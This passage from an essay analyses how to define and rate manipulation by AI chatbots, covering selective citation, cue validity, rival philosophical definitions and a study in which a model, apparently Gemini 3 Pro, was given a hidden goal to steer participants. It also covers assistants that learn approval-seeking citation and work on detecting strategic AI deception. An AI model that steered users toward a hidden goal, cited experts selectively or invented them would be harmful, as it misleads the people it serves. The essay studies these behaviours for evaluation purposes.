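Parmer also describes a case that the repaired definition may miss. A grocer puts snacks with high profit margins by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that seems good enough, which is a reasonable way to save effort, yet Parmer thinks the grocer manipulates them by relying on it. If customers take the front display as a sign of quality, the cue is misleading. If they just want to finish their shopping, nothing has misled them, since the snacks are as satisfactory as they look. The repaired definition then doesn't count the display as manipulation, though Parmer does. A chatbot that lists snacks in order of profit is an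 easier case, because someone who asks it for a recommendation will expect the first item to be there because it suits him, so the order misleads him.

### The thirst drug

Douglas argues that Levy's and Schmidt's defences also cover cases they shouldn't. In his main example, prisoners drink too little because the cafeteria, the only place they can eat, is cool. The staff openly spray a hormone into the air that increases thirst, which leads some prisoners to take a cup of water they otherwise wouldn't have taken. The body produces the same hormone when it lacks water, and thirst generally leads people to drink when they should. So on Schmidt's account, the drug doesn't work through an irrational process, and it makes the prisoners' responses serve their ends better. Yet the staff don't seem to be treating the prisoners as rational agents.

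Schmidt can't explain the difference by saying that the drug acts on the body, because spoken advice does too, by vibrating the listener's eardrums. A better answer is that advice gives prisoners a reason to drink and the drug doesn't. But putting food at eye level may not give people a reason to choose it either.

Levy would say that it does, because people take the placement as a recommendation. Douglas replies that perceiving a recommendation isn't the same as recognising one. He imagines a woman who finds receipts on the ground and always assumes that someone dropped them to recommend the shop. Even if someone once did, she hasn't recognised a recommendation, because she would have seen one anyway. Shoppers may be in a similar position. In a food-placement field experiment that Douglas cites, only 3 of 91 participants correctly identified the nudge afterwards, and the nudge worked equally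 well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* likewise reports that nudges have proved as effective with an explanation as without one. If people were responding to an intention to recommend something, we could reasonably expect them to respond more strongly when they knew about it.

Levy could say instead that a nudge gives people a reason whenever their response to it depends on whether they really have that reason. But the staff could use a drug that works much better on dehydrated prisoners. The prisoners' response would then closely track their need for water, so by this standard the drug would also give them a reason to drink.

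The repaired definition supplies a partial reply. Thirst is a cue that the body needs water. If the drug makes people thirsty whether or not they need water, it produces a counterfeit cue, and Levy can object to that. He can't make the same objection to the drug that tracks dehydration, since the thirst it causes is accurate. Levy and Schmidt could reply that the staff treat the prisoners as rational but wrong them in another way, by putting a drug into their bodies without consent. Douglas mentions that the drug may infringe their right to bodily integrity. He leaves open whether Levy and Schmidt should look for differences like these or accept that some such drugs do treat people as rational. The reply about consent implies that someone can deliver an honest cue in a wrongful way, but this matters little for rating chatbots, since they influence people through words and images.

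Douglas's evidence matters more for chatbots. The repaired definition requires only that a cue be informative, not that people recognise why someone presented it. But if people respond to prominent food whatever the motive for placing it there, they will respond just as readily when the motive is profit.

### Selective citation

Genuine cues can also mislead. A persuader can mislead people by citing only the experts who agree with him, even if those experts are real and sincerely hold the opinions he reports. This is called selective citation, which means showing only the true cues that favour one side without saying that others were left out.

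Suppose a persuader asks k experts about a claim. Each expert endorses it with a probability of 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false, independently of the others. If at least one endorses the claim, the persuader shows the listener one endorsement and doesn't mention the other experts. The listener initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.

With one expert, the listener should move from 0.5 to 0.80, as in the earlier calculation for a single competent expert. With more, it depends on what he knows. A listener who is aware of the selection realises that the persuader would have shown him an endorsement if *any* of the k experts had given one. So he has learned only that the number of endorsements wasn't zero. He can work out what that is worth in three steps:

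1. If the claim is true, each expert withholds endorsement with a probability of 0.2, so all k withhold it with a probability of 0.2^k. The persuader gets at least one endorsement with a probability of 1 − 0.2^k.
2. If the claim is false, each expert withholds endorsement with a probability of 0.8. The persuader gets at least one endorsement with a probability of 1 − 0.8^k.
3. By Bayes' rule, with equal starting probabilities, P(true | endorsement shown) = (1 − 0.2^k) / [(1 − 0.2^k) + (1 − 0.8^k)].

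For five experts, 0.2^5 is 0.00032 and 0.8^5 is 0.32768. The listener's probability is therefore 0.99968 / (0.99968 + 0.67232), or about 0.60.

| Experts consulted (k) | Chance of an endorsement to show if the claim is true | Chance of an endorsement to show if the claim is false | Listener who knows of the selection | Listener who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.80 |
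| 5 | 99.97% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.80 |

A persuader who consults ten experts can find a real endorsement for about nine false claims in ten. An endorsement from such a persuader is therefore almost no evidence that a claim is true, and the informed listener's probability falls towards 0.5 as k, the number of experts consulted, increases. The uninformed listener's probability stays at 0.80 because he assumes the persuader asked only one expert.

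The full results may be much worse for the claim than this. Suppose the persuader asked five experts and only one endorsed it. An endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and a refusal divides them by 4. One endorsement and four refusals leave odds of 1 to 64, or a probability of about 0.015. The uninformed listener, who sees only the endorsement, gives the claim a probability of 0.80.

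Quoting more experts doesn't solve the problem. If the persuader asks ten experts and shows two endorsements whenever he gets at least two, a listener who doesn't know he is doing this will end up about 94% confident in the claim, while one who knows will be only about 62% confident.

Listeners seldom know how many experts a speaker consulted. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker asked one expert or ten. On seeing an endorsement, he should give the claim a probability of about 0.62. If the speaker asked only one expert, the endorsement warrants 0.80, so an honest speaker loses much of his credibility because of the listener's reasonable suspicion.

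Levy's nudges to reason can also involve selection. A Republican who corrects a myth about a Democratic policy is persuasive because Republicans rarely have a motive to do so. But a campaigner who searches through several hundred Republicans for one who will support his claim may well find one even if the claim is false. Although the speaker is sincere and is speaking against his own political interests, his statement is then weaker evidence than it appears. Whether such a nudge makes people more responsive to evidence depends partly on how hard someone had to look for the source.

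### Persuasion that makes cues less reliable

A human campaigner needs time to search for a persuasive endorsement. A language model with access to a large collection of documents can quickly look through thousands of statements and choose the one most likely to persuade a particular user. If its developer rewards it for changing minds, it has an incentive to use an endorsement whenever doing so helps persuade the user, whether or not the endorsed claim is true.

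Such a system can also make the cue less reliable. Suppose people encounter 100 expert endorsements, of which 80 support true claims and 20 support false ones. Anyone who believes all of them is right 80% of the time. Persuasive systems then add 300 endorsements chosen without regard to truth, half of which happen to support true claims. Now 230 of the 400 endorsements support true claims, so the cue's validity has fallen to about 58%. People who follow it are using the same rule as before, but their environment has made the rule less accurate. If they notice and stop trusting endorsements, they lose a useful guide, and honest experts lose some of their audience.

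The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen studies hostile environments, whose features exploit weaknesses in how people form beliefs. He argues that shortcuts will always differ from ideal reasoning in ways that others can exploit. One of his examples is the feeling of clarity. People often stop inquiring once they feel they understand something, and this is usually sensible. But someone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop too soon. A fluent chatbot could easily do this by accident, since it can explain a false theory as clearly as a true one.

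Manipulators can also exploit repetition. Levy's 2017 paper describes evidence that repeated claims become easier to process, and that people are more likely to believe claims they process easily. In one experiment he cites, participants read health claims labelled true or false. After a delay, they were more likely to remember false claims as true than the reverse. Repetition is some evidence for a claim when many people have checked it for themselves and reached the same view, but not when one system has posted it a thousand times under different names.

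These outcomes aren't inevitable, because people may learn to prefer cues that are harder to fake, such as a track record they can check. Schmidt's argument also applies here, since developers can change the environment so that people's heuristics serve them better. For example, if an assistant reported how many experts it had found on each side, its citations would be more informative without users having to become more suspicious.

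### Truth, relevance and selection

A rater can apply the repaired definition by asking three questions about any cue that a message relies on:

- **Truth:** does the fact that the cue reports or implies exist?
- **Relevance:** in the listener's situation, does the cue indicate what he will take it to indicate, and strongly enough to support the belief or choice that the message encourages?
- **Selection:** if he knew how someone chose this cue and what they left out, should he draw a different conclusion?

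The question about relevance concerns cue validity, which depends on the environment, so the rater has to choose one. The right environment is the narrowest class of cases that the persuader can identify, as with the company that sets poor privacy defaults.

| Message | Truth | Relevance | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health assistant reports a real consensus about statins | Passes | Passes | Passes, if it leaves out no serious dissent |
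| A health assistant quotes an invented cardiologist | Fails | Would pass if the cardiologist were real and competent | Does not arise |
| A shop truthfully says that most customers choose a warranty | Passes | Passes where customers have similar needs | Fails if the shop hides return figures that show most of them regretted it |
| A letter says that screening reduces breast cancer deaths by 20% | Passes | Fails as a guide to the size of the benefit | Fails, since it omits that the fall is from 5 to 4 in 1,000 |
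| A chatbot shows one endorsement after checking ten experts | Passes | Passes for an expert chosen without regard to his opinion | Fails |

The three questions avoid the error reading's problem with luck. An accurate report of a consensus passes even if the experts later prove wrong, and an invented consensus fails even if the drug works. Raters no longer need to know the right answer about every drug, but they do need to know how reliable a cue is and where it came from. They often can't learn this from the text of a message, since a single quotation looks the same whether the chatbot searched one source or ten thousand.

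The question about selection is the hardest to apply because all communication leaves things out. A defence lawyer presents only evidence that favours her client, but she doesn't mislead a jury that knows her role and will hear from the prosecution. Omissions mislead when listeners don't allow for them, so the answer depends on what people expect. Many users probably expect a general assistant to give a balanced answer, so if it argues for only one side, it should say so.

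False alarms complicate the question about relevance. Levy's 2017 paper excludes from reasoning any mechanism that produces mostly false positives, because it doesn't reliably track the truth. In his magazine essay, however, he says that it isn't irrational to jump away from something that might be a snake. Suppose a bite is 200 times as bad for a walker as having to jump. Jumping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 200, so the walker may be right to jump even if there is no snake 99 times out of 100. For the same reason, a bank's warning about possible fraud can be honest even when most such warnings prove mistaken. The rater should ask whether the cue justifies the response, and shouldn't require the danger to be probable. But scammers can also defend their false warnings by saying that it's better to be safe.

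Sometimes nobody knows what people take a cue to mean. A shop can mislead shoppers with a product's prominent position if they read it as a recommendation, but if they just reach for what they see, there may be no implied claim to assess. The three questions don't apply to influence that works without any cue, such as nagging.

Finally, a language model may invent a cardiologist by mistake. The cue still fails the question about truth, and the patient who believes it is as misled as he would be by a planned deception. It is less clear whether the model has *manipulated* him, since many people would say that manipulation requires an aim, and none of the three questions is about aims.

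## Definitions that do not mention biases

The three questions about truth, relevance and selection leave some cases unsettled, such as nagging or a model citing an expert it invented by mistake. Another way to answer the ecological objection is to define manipulation without mentioning heuristics or biases. Under such a definition, an honest appeal to experts can't count as manipulation merely because it triggers a heuristic.

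Three invented cases help to compare the definitions on offer:

1. **Honest citation.** A health assistant truthfully tells a patient that cardiologists overwhelmingly recommend statins for people like him. Its developer trained it to report what the evidence supports.
2. **Selected experts.** A supplement company's chatbot looks up what ten cardiologists think of a pill. Two recommend it and eight don't. On the company's instructions, the chatbot quotes the two and doesn't mention the eight.
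3. **Rewarded citation.** A developer trains an assistant only on users' approval. Users like answers that cite experts, so the assistant learns to cite them. Asked about statins, it gives the same true sentence as the honest assistant.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from eight examples of manipulation. In one, a charity doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries. In another, a man sulks until his friend gives in. The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks that what unites them is an attempt to lead someone astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, and says that people act manipulatively when they try to move someone else's levers away from those settings:

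- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to a belief if and only if it is relevant to their situation.
- Desires should fit what people believe they have most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters most.

Noggle uses the influencer's own opinion of what the ideal settings are. This makes manipulation similar to lying, since a person who asserts something she believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. It also means that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate, even if his beliefs about the product are unreasonable. Noggle accepts that even a racist who stirs up fears he believes are justified isn't acting manipulatively, but adds that sincere racism may be worse than manipulation.

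Noggle rejects any list of inherently manipulative influences, because the same technique can lead people astray or help them. Someone who vividly describes starving children to a friend is appealing to his emotions, but she isn't manipulating him if she is trying to make him care as much as she thinks he should. The same reasoning applies to heuristics, so the honest assistant isn't manipulating anyone.

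Sulking and nagging are harder to explain as attempts to mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 covers them by treating akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment of what is best, as another kind of mistake. If a chatbot asks a user forty times to renew a subscription, and he renews it while still thinking he should cancel, he makes this mistake. He doesn't make it if he decides that the fee is worth paying to stop the requests, but many people would say that the chatbot manipulated him in that case too.

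### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues that Noggle's account and the version based on mistakes both miss two sorts of manipulation. The first can arise from automated A/B testing, in which software shows visitors different versions of a web page and adopts whichever works best. That version may contain a "dark pattern", such as a subscription that is exhausting to cancel. The site's owner wanted more sales but didn't intend to trick anyone, and may never have looked at the page. The second comes from AI systems that have no intentions, or none that anyone can identify.

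Klenk's own definition has two conditions. The influence must aim at some effect, and the aim of revealing reasons to the person must not explain the choice of method. The site's owner meets both, because he let the software choose whatever sold most. Klenk originally called such influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that the word wrongly suggested laziness. Manipulators often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether they reveal reasons.

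An "aim" here can be a function instead of an intention. Klenk's example is a recommender system's suggestion to watch another video. If the suggestion's function is to keep people watching and not to reveal reasons for watching, it is manipulative whether or not anyone intended that. The rewarded citation is also manipulative, since its function is to win approval. By Klenk's definition, the supplement company manipulates if its managers chose the two quotations because they would sell the pill, even if they sincerely believe in it.

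This definition may include too much. Klenk agrees that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation. But a candidate usually chooses a suit for its effect, and the aim of revealing reasons to hire her hardly explains the choice. Klenk could reply that the suit shows she takes the interview seriously, but by that standard much advertising reveals reasons too. He also admits that his account may make all generative AI manipulative, since language models produce text without concern for truth. If so, the definition would not help a developer decide which outputs to prevent.

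### What people would endorse if they were better informed

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effects on the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". It is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour in some choice further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

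To "endorse" a choice is to judge it appropriate in her actual circumstances from this better-informed position. For example, someone about to take an unfamiliar drug should read the leaflet first. Her informed self would endorse her reading it, even though that self already knows its contents and has no need to read it.

The definition of deception can be made numerical. Suppose a patient is 50% confident that a drug will help him and would settle on 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A message that raises his confidence to 65% isn't deceptive, because it leaves him 5 percentage points from 60% instead of 10. A message that raises it to 80% is deceptive, although it moves him in the right direction, because it leaves him 20 points away. For questions with more than two answers, Christian Tarsney suggests using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

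This account answers the ecological objection. Tarsney notes that an AI system might bypass someone's deliberation because it is so trustworthy that she simply believes it, or might use heuristics to lead her to wise choices. Neither is a problem on his view if she would endorse the result on informed reflection. True statements can still be deceptive on this account, as in his example of a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a more credible organisation gave its award to a competitor.

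The definition applies to a particular question or choice, so the same message can be classified differently for different questions or choices. If the supplement works, and customers would want it after reading all the evidence, quoting only the two favourable cardiologists doesn't manipulate customers into buying it. But the quotations may still deceive them about how many cardiologists recommend it.

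### Where the verdicts differ

| Is it manipulation? | Noggle (1996) | Klenk | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest citation | No | No | No, if the patient would endorse taking the statin when better informed |
| Selected experts | Yes, if the company thinks the other eight opinions matter and wants customers to overlook them | Yes, if the company chose the quotations to sell the pill | Yes, if better-informed customers would decide against the pill |
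| Rewarded citation | No, since nobody is trying to lead the patient astray | Yes, since winning approval explains the citation | No, if the patient would endorse taking the statin when better informed |

Under all three accounts, the honest citation can count as acceptable without defining what it means to "exploit" a heuristic. Quoting selected experts can count as manipulative under all three, but the verdict depends on what the company believed for Noggle, on why it chose those quotations for Klenk, and on what customers would think if they knew more for Tarsney.

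Tarsney's and Klenk's definitions differ most clearly on the rewarded citation, because the patient reads exactly the same words as in the honest case. Tarsney's verdict seems right about whether this answer served the patient badly. But Klenk's is a useful warning about the assistant, which will probably also learn to cite experts in favour of a useless pill if users approve of that too.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. In the rewarded case there may be no difference, since an honest assistant would give the same answer, so one comparison can't show that a system isn't indifferent. An evaluator would have to ask about many drugs, including some that experts reject, and see whether the citations change with the evidence.

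The accounts also differ on the case of the cardiologist whom a model invents by mistake, if the drug he recommends is one the patient needs. On Noggle's account, the model doesn't manipulate the patient unless it is trying to mislead him. Klenk can count the case as manipulation if the model cites experts because citations win approval. For Tarsney, the model deceives the patient about whether the cardiologist exists but doesn't manipulate his choice of drug.

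### Whether the dispute over rationality returns

Each definition avoids the word "bias", but anyone applying it still has to decide what counts as a mistake, a reason or a better condition for judgment. They could again have to choose between consistency and accuracy as standards of error.

Noggle's ideals can be reconciled with ecological rationality because he judges an attempt to influence someone by the influencer's own opinion of what is best for that person. Suppose a statistician teaches someone to use take-the-best, a rule that ignores most of the cues she could use. If people should attend to everything relevant, he is leading her away from the ideal, even if the rule improves her predictions. But he thinks that ignoring the other cues is best for her, so he isn't trying to lead her astray.

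On Noggle's account, whether someone is manipulating depends on their own view of what counts as an error. Two surgeons might both tell patients that 90% of people survive an operation, knowing that more patients will agree to it than if they were told that 10% die. One has read Kahneman and Tversky, thinks that patients who respond to the wording are making an error, and wants them to make it. The other has read Gigerenzer and thinks the wording gives patients useful information about the alternative to surgery. Noggle's account implies that only the first is manipulating, although their patients hear the same thing. Other philosophers, including Hanna, say that manipulation involves an *objectively* faulty state of mind. This view would treat the two surgeons alike, but applying it requires settling which of them is right about framing.

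Klenk's account can leave open whether the listener made an error, but it has to settle what counts as revealing a reason. Levy thinks a prominent place in a cafeteria can give people a reason to choose a food, and Douglas doubts it. A manager could put fruit at eye level in order to reveal a reason if Levy is right, but this is much less clear if Douglas is right. Klenk acknowledges that his account needs more detail here, and points to the philosophical literature on evidence and good deliberation.

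Tarsney tries hardest to avoid the dispute. He wants a standard that evaluators can test by putting people in roughly semi-ideal conditions and recording what they conclude, so he doesn't assume that they reason well. He worries that an objective standard would permit, or even require, systems to deceive people for their own good. For instance, a system might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are safe.

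The drawback is that the standard for deception can include a person's own errors. Suppose a gambler would still believe in overdue numbers after reading everything written about roulette. On Tarsney's definition, a casino that encourages this belief isn't deceiving him, but a friend who talks him out of it is. Tarsney's proposals for public debate rely on the hope that people who hear both sides will respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously. That is plausible for many questions, but it is an assumption about human rationality.

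An evaluator applying Tarsney's test also has to decide how to present the information. Most of the gynaecologists in the mammogram experiment answered incorrectly until they learned to use natural frequencies. If the evaluator gave patients all the evidence on screening as conditional probabilities, many might confidently endorse a wrong answer, and the test would count a message that corrected them as deceptive. She could choose the clearer format instead, but she would then be relying on a view about which answers are errors. This matters less when the facts are simple and people agree about them once they see them, as with how many cardiologists recommend a pill.

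### The cost of applying each definition

Noggle recognises that it is hard to know what an influencer intends. To tell whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making him angry, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that a norm against manipulation works better as a guide to one's own conscience than as a basis for blaming or punishing others. That is sensible advice for people, but a developer can't rely on a chatbot to apply the norm to itself.

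In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) proposes a way to attribute something like aims to AI systems. His "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" are any internal states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do, so that the system acts to promote what it g-desires, given what it g-believes. Even a thermostat has them in an extremely limited form. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false that it g-believes to be false, and does so because it g-desires that she believe it and g-believes its behaviour will have this effect.

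Berger's definition concerns deception, but one could adapt Noggle's account in the same way and ask whether a system g-desires that people make mistakes. We could then apply the account to AI without settling whether machines have minds. The false negatives would remain, because the assistant that cites experts to win approval may have no g-desire about whether users' beliefs are true.

Berger sees an advantage in a selective definition. He objects that behavioural definitions such as Tarsney's include simple, less dangerous forms of deception and don't help researchers work out which internal mechanisms to look for. Tarsney avoids mental states because, he argues, a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is "going on inside its head". Tarsney grants that intentions may help to predict behaviour, since a system that intends to deceive might do so in a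 wider range of circumstances. A developer could reasonably use Berger's definition to look for scheming systems and Tarsney's to protect customers.

Klenk's functional reading is easier to apply than a test of intentions, because developers know what they rewarded. But the reward doesn't fully determine what a system learns. Tarsney makes a related objection to defining manipulation as behaviour that looks *as if* it pursues an incentive. A system's behaviour as a whole may not fit any coherent set of incentives, yet still push people consistently in one direction.

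Tarsney's definition requires evidence about people instead. For many people and questions, evaluators would have to record what each person believes or chooses before and after talking to the system, and what they endorse under something close to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model would take thousands of hours of work, and companies can cheaply produce new variants of any model, so he calls such testing "not remotely realistic to do at scale".

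Tarsney proposes to automate part of the job with "defensive systems", AI systems that check other systems' statements and add missing context. Developers might train one by rewarding comments that bring people closer to the conclusions others reached after sustained inquiry. They would need to collect those conclusions only once for each generation of models. Tarsney would also like AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. This record would also help raters apply Klenk's definition. In the supplement chatbot's case, a rater would see two genuine quotations in the message but would need the prompt to see the instruction to leave the others out.

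### Biases as a warning sign

A rater cannot apply any of these definitions to a message just by reading it. This is the best argument for keeping the list of biases and heuristics as a way to decide which messages to investigate. A rater can quickly spot a default, a deadline or an appeal to the majority, then look for the facts that a proper definition requires.

Some philosophical accounts treat the exploitation of weaknesses in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. Influences resemble clear cases of it to varying degrees, and the features that increase the resemblance include exploiting someone's psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, and unwanted effects on the person. Cohen's view makes exploitation part of what manipulation is, whereas a warning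 sign is only evidence of it, but under either approach, the involvement of a heuristic doesn't settle whether an influence is manipulative. Anne Barnhill argues that applied ethics often doesn't need an agreed definition, and can instead identify the特 specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

El-Sayed and colleagues already grade mechanisms by risk. They say that deception and a lack of transparency always carry a high risk of harming someone's decision-making, so both rank above default rules. A developer could therefore keep their map of mechanisms and remove "heuristics" from the definition.

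Klenk's work suggests an objection, because he doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from features of the text. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!", for example, can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. The weak form of the ecological objection supports this doubt, since a feature that is equally common in honest and manipulative messages is no evidence of manipulation.

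Some features may still be useful as warning signs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative. If 60% of manipulative messages and 60% of honest ones cite experts, a rater who checks every message that cites experts will read 600 and find that 10% are manipulative, the same proportion as among all messages. If 40% of manipulative messages but only 5% of honest ones set a deadline without giving a reason, a rater who checks for such deadlines will read 85 messages and find that 40, or about 47%, are manipulative. An unexplained deadline would then be a good warning sign but a bad definition of manipulation, because 45 of the messages that have one are honest and 60 of the manipulative messages lack one.

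Researchers would have to measure such rates and remeasure them as systems change, because a system that loses reward for setting deadlines may switch to another tactic. Developers would also have to avoid penalising the sign itself. If they penalised every message that cites experts, the health assistant might stop telling patients what cardiologists think and leave them to interpret the trials on their own.

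## Rating AI messages for manipulation

A list of warning signs is useful to a developer only if raters can apply it consistently and the signs are associated with harm. Akbulut and colleagues tested both conditions in nine studies with 10,101 participants, using their employer's model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran one study for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India).

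Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then gave an opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn in one of three ways:

- Explicit steering: participants chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: participants chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. The researchers told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
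- Flip cards: participants turned over cards that argued for one side, and had no contact with the model.

In the policy studies, the model might try to persuade someone that the police shouldn't use live facial recognition. Participants could then sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups.

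The researchers then counted eight cues in the model's responses: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, othering and maligning, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, social conformity pressure, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. A second language model rated only the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on that subject.

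Of the model's responses, 30.3% contained at least one cue with explicit steering, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. In simulated conversations where the model had no side to argue and just helped an artificial user decide, the figure was 1.9%. So the model used the cues more often when it had a goal to promote, even if nobody had asked it to use them. The simulated figure isn't strictly comparable, though, because the model used more cues with artificial users than with real people.

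### Cues and influence

In the policy studies, a model's influence did not rise with the number of cues in its messages, so the quick method of counting cues before release would not have predicted influence there. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of participants.

| Public policy | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses containing a cue | Does not apply | 8.8% | 30.3% |
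| Participants on the other side who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Participants already neutral or on that side whose view grew much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Participants who signed a petition for that side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Participants who donated to that side | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but none of the differences in influence between the two AI groups was statistically significant. Explicit steering had more effect on beliefs in the other two subjects. In health, for example, 55% of participants switched to the supplement the model recommended, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. But nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues caused the difference.

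Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who encountered maligning, or doubts about their environment, were more likely to. These correlations are weak evidence about what each cue does. The researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests, and they revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The model may also have used appeals to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* raises the same problem about flattery, which might persuade people or might be how a model responds to someone who has just agreed with it. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by inserting or removing a cue at random in otherwise similar conversations.

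The results therefore limit what a developer can predict from a count of cues, but they don't show whether the cues are manipulative. A swindler who invents a deadline has tried to manipulate his customer even if she walks away, and a doctor who changes a patient's mind with good evidence hasn't manipulated him. Akbulut and colleagues also separate the harm of being subjected to manipulation from the harm of its results, and they call their measure of influence "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The experiments also couldn't show whether a heuristic had led anyone into error, since there is no agreed right answer about facial recognition.

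The flip cards used for comparison were one-sided by design, so participants in all three groups saw selected arguments. The experiments therefore don't compare a conversation with a balanced account.

Many participants don't seem to have allowed for this selection. After the policy conversations with non-explicit steering, they gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 to the statement that the chatbot had provided a balanced and objective perspective. In finance, they gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The chatbot had instructions to win them over to one side. About 91% of the responses with non-explicit steering contained none of the eight cues, but they all came from a model that was hiding its purpose. The repaired test, which covers truth, relevance and selection, would give a rater reason to worry about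 many of those responses.

### Which cues an honest message can contain

According to the ecological objection, a list of cues is too broad if an honest message can match it. The appendix to the experiments defines each cue, so we can check whether their list is too broad.

| Cue | Does the definition require something false, exaggerated or unfair? | An honest message that could match |
|---|---|---|
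| Appeal to fear | Yes, the message must exaggerate a danger or invent one | None |
| False promises | Yes, the promised reward must be highly unlikely | None |
| Othering and maligning | Partly, since blame must be unfair but other negative descriptions of a group need not be | Tobacco companies hid evidence about smoking |
| False urgency or scarcity | Only in the name, since the definition covers emphasising any limited timeframe | Voter registration closes tomorrow |
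| Appeal to guilt | No | Texting while driving puts other people in danger |
| Doubt in one's environment | No | The website you are quoting invented that interview |
| Doubt in one's perception | No, though it includes gaslighting | You have misremembered the dose on the label |
| Social conformity pressure | No | Most of your colleagues have already had the safety training |

Only two of the eight definitions clearly exclude honest messages. The other six are close to the trigger reading, on which a message exploits a bias whenever it sets off a heuristic. A sensible rater may exclude the honest examples anyway, especially since the word "pressure" suggests more than a plain statement. But the rater would then be using their own idea of manipulation to decide something the definition should settle.

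The longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues is just as mixed. "Fake expertise" requires falsity, so a true report that cardiologists recommend statins doesn't match it. "Fearmongering" requires someone to exaggerate or invent a danger, but "anchoring" and "default rule" have no such requirement. The example of anchoring is a model answering a question about the most important political issues, where the topics it raises may guide what the user thinks about next. Any answer would do the same. The example of a default is a developer showing people sample uses of a model, which is ordinary help.

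El-Sayed and colleagues put cherry-picking in the same intermediate-risk category as defaults, but it belongs in a different one because leaving out the evidence against a claim is much closer to deception than choosing which sample question to display. A developer who adopted the repaired test could move cherry-picking to the highest risk level and move defaults down, except those that suit only the company.

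How a rater should judge a true warning can depend heavily on details the lists leave out. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a drug would raise a patient's risk of a heart attack over five years from 8 in 100 to 10 in 100. An assistant could tell him that, or that stopping raises his risk by a quarter, or that people who stop this drug have died. All three statements could be true. The first is a fair warning. The second may mislead him in the same way as the 20% figure in the screening letters, and the third gives him no idea how large the risk is. A rater who asks only whether the assistant has exaggerated might pass all three, and the question about relevance separates them better.

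Raters disagree more about a true majority statistic, such as the shop's figure for warranties. It fits El-Sayed and colleagues' description of social conformity pressure, but the definition in the experiments requires the message to create pressure. One rater might therefore flag it and another might not, without either finding out whether the warranty suits the customer.

### How well the judge agreed with people

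Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. Of the responses it flagged, 92.8% contained the cue, and it flagged 93.8% of the responses that contained it.

The judge did much worse on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of it had flagged. Measured against human raters working from written definitions, its accuracy there was 57.3%, and only 69.9% of its flags were right. Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the ordinary raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do, which may be so, but agreement of 0.15 is still very low.

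We can't apply the 69.9% to the main results, because the hard set deliberately left out obvious negatives. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large to dismiss as noise. But the rates are uncertain, and the definitions may be part of the reason. If a definition leaves unclear whether a true deadline counts, two careful people can disagree about the same message. Researchers could test this by changing each definition to require falsity or unfairness and checking whether agreement improves.

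High agreement wouldn't be enough either. Raters could agree perfectly about which messages mention a majority without learning which of those messages mislead anyone.

### Influence through apparent facts

The lists can flag honest messages, and the list of eight cues can also miss seriously misleading ones entirely.

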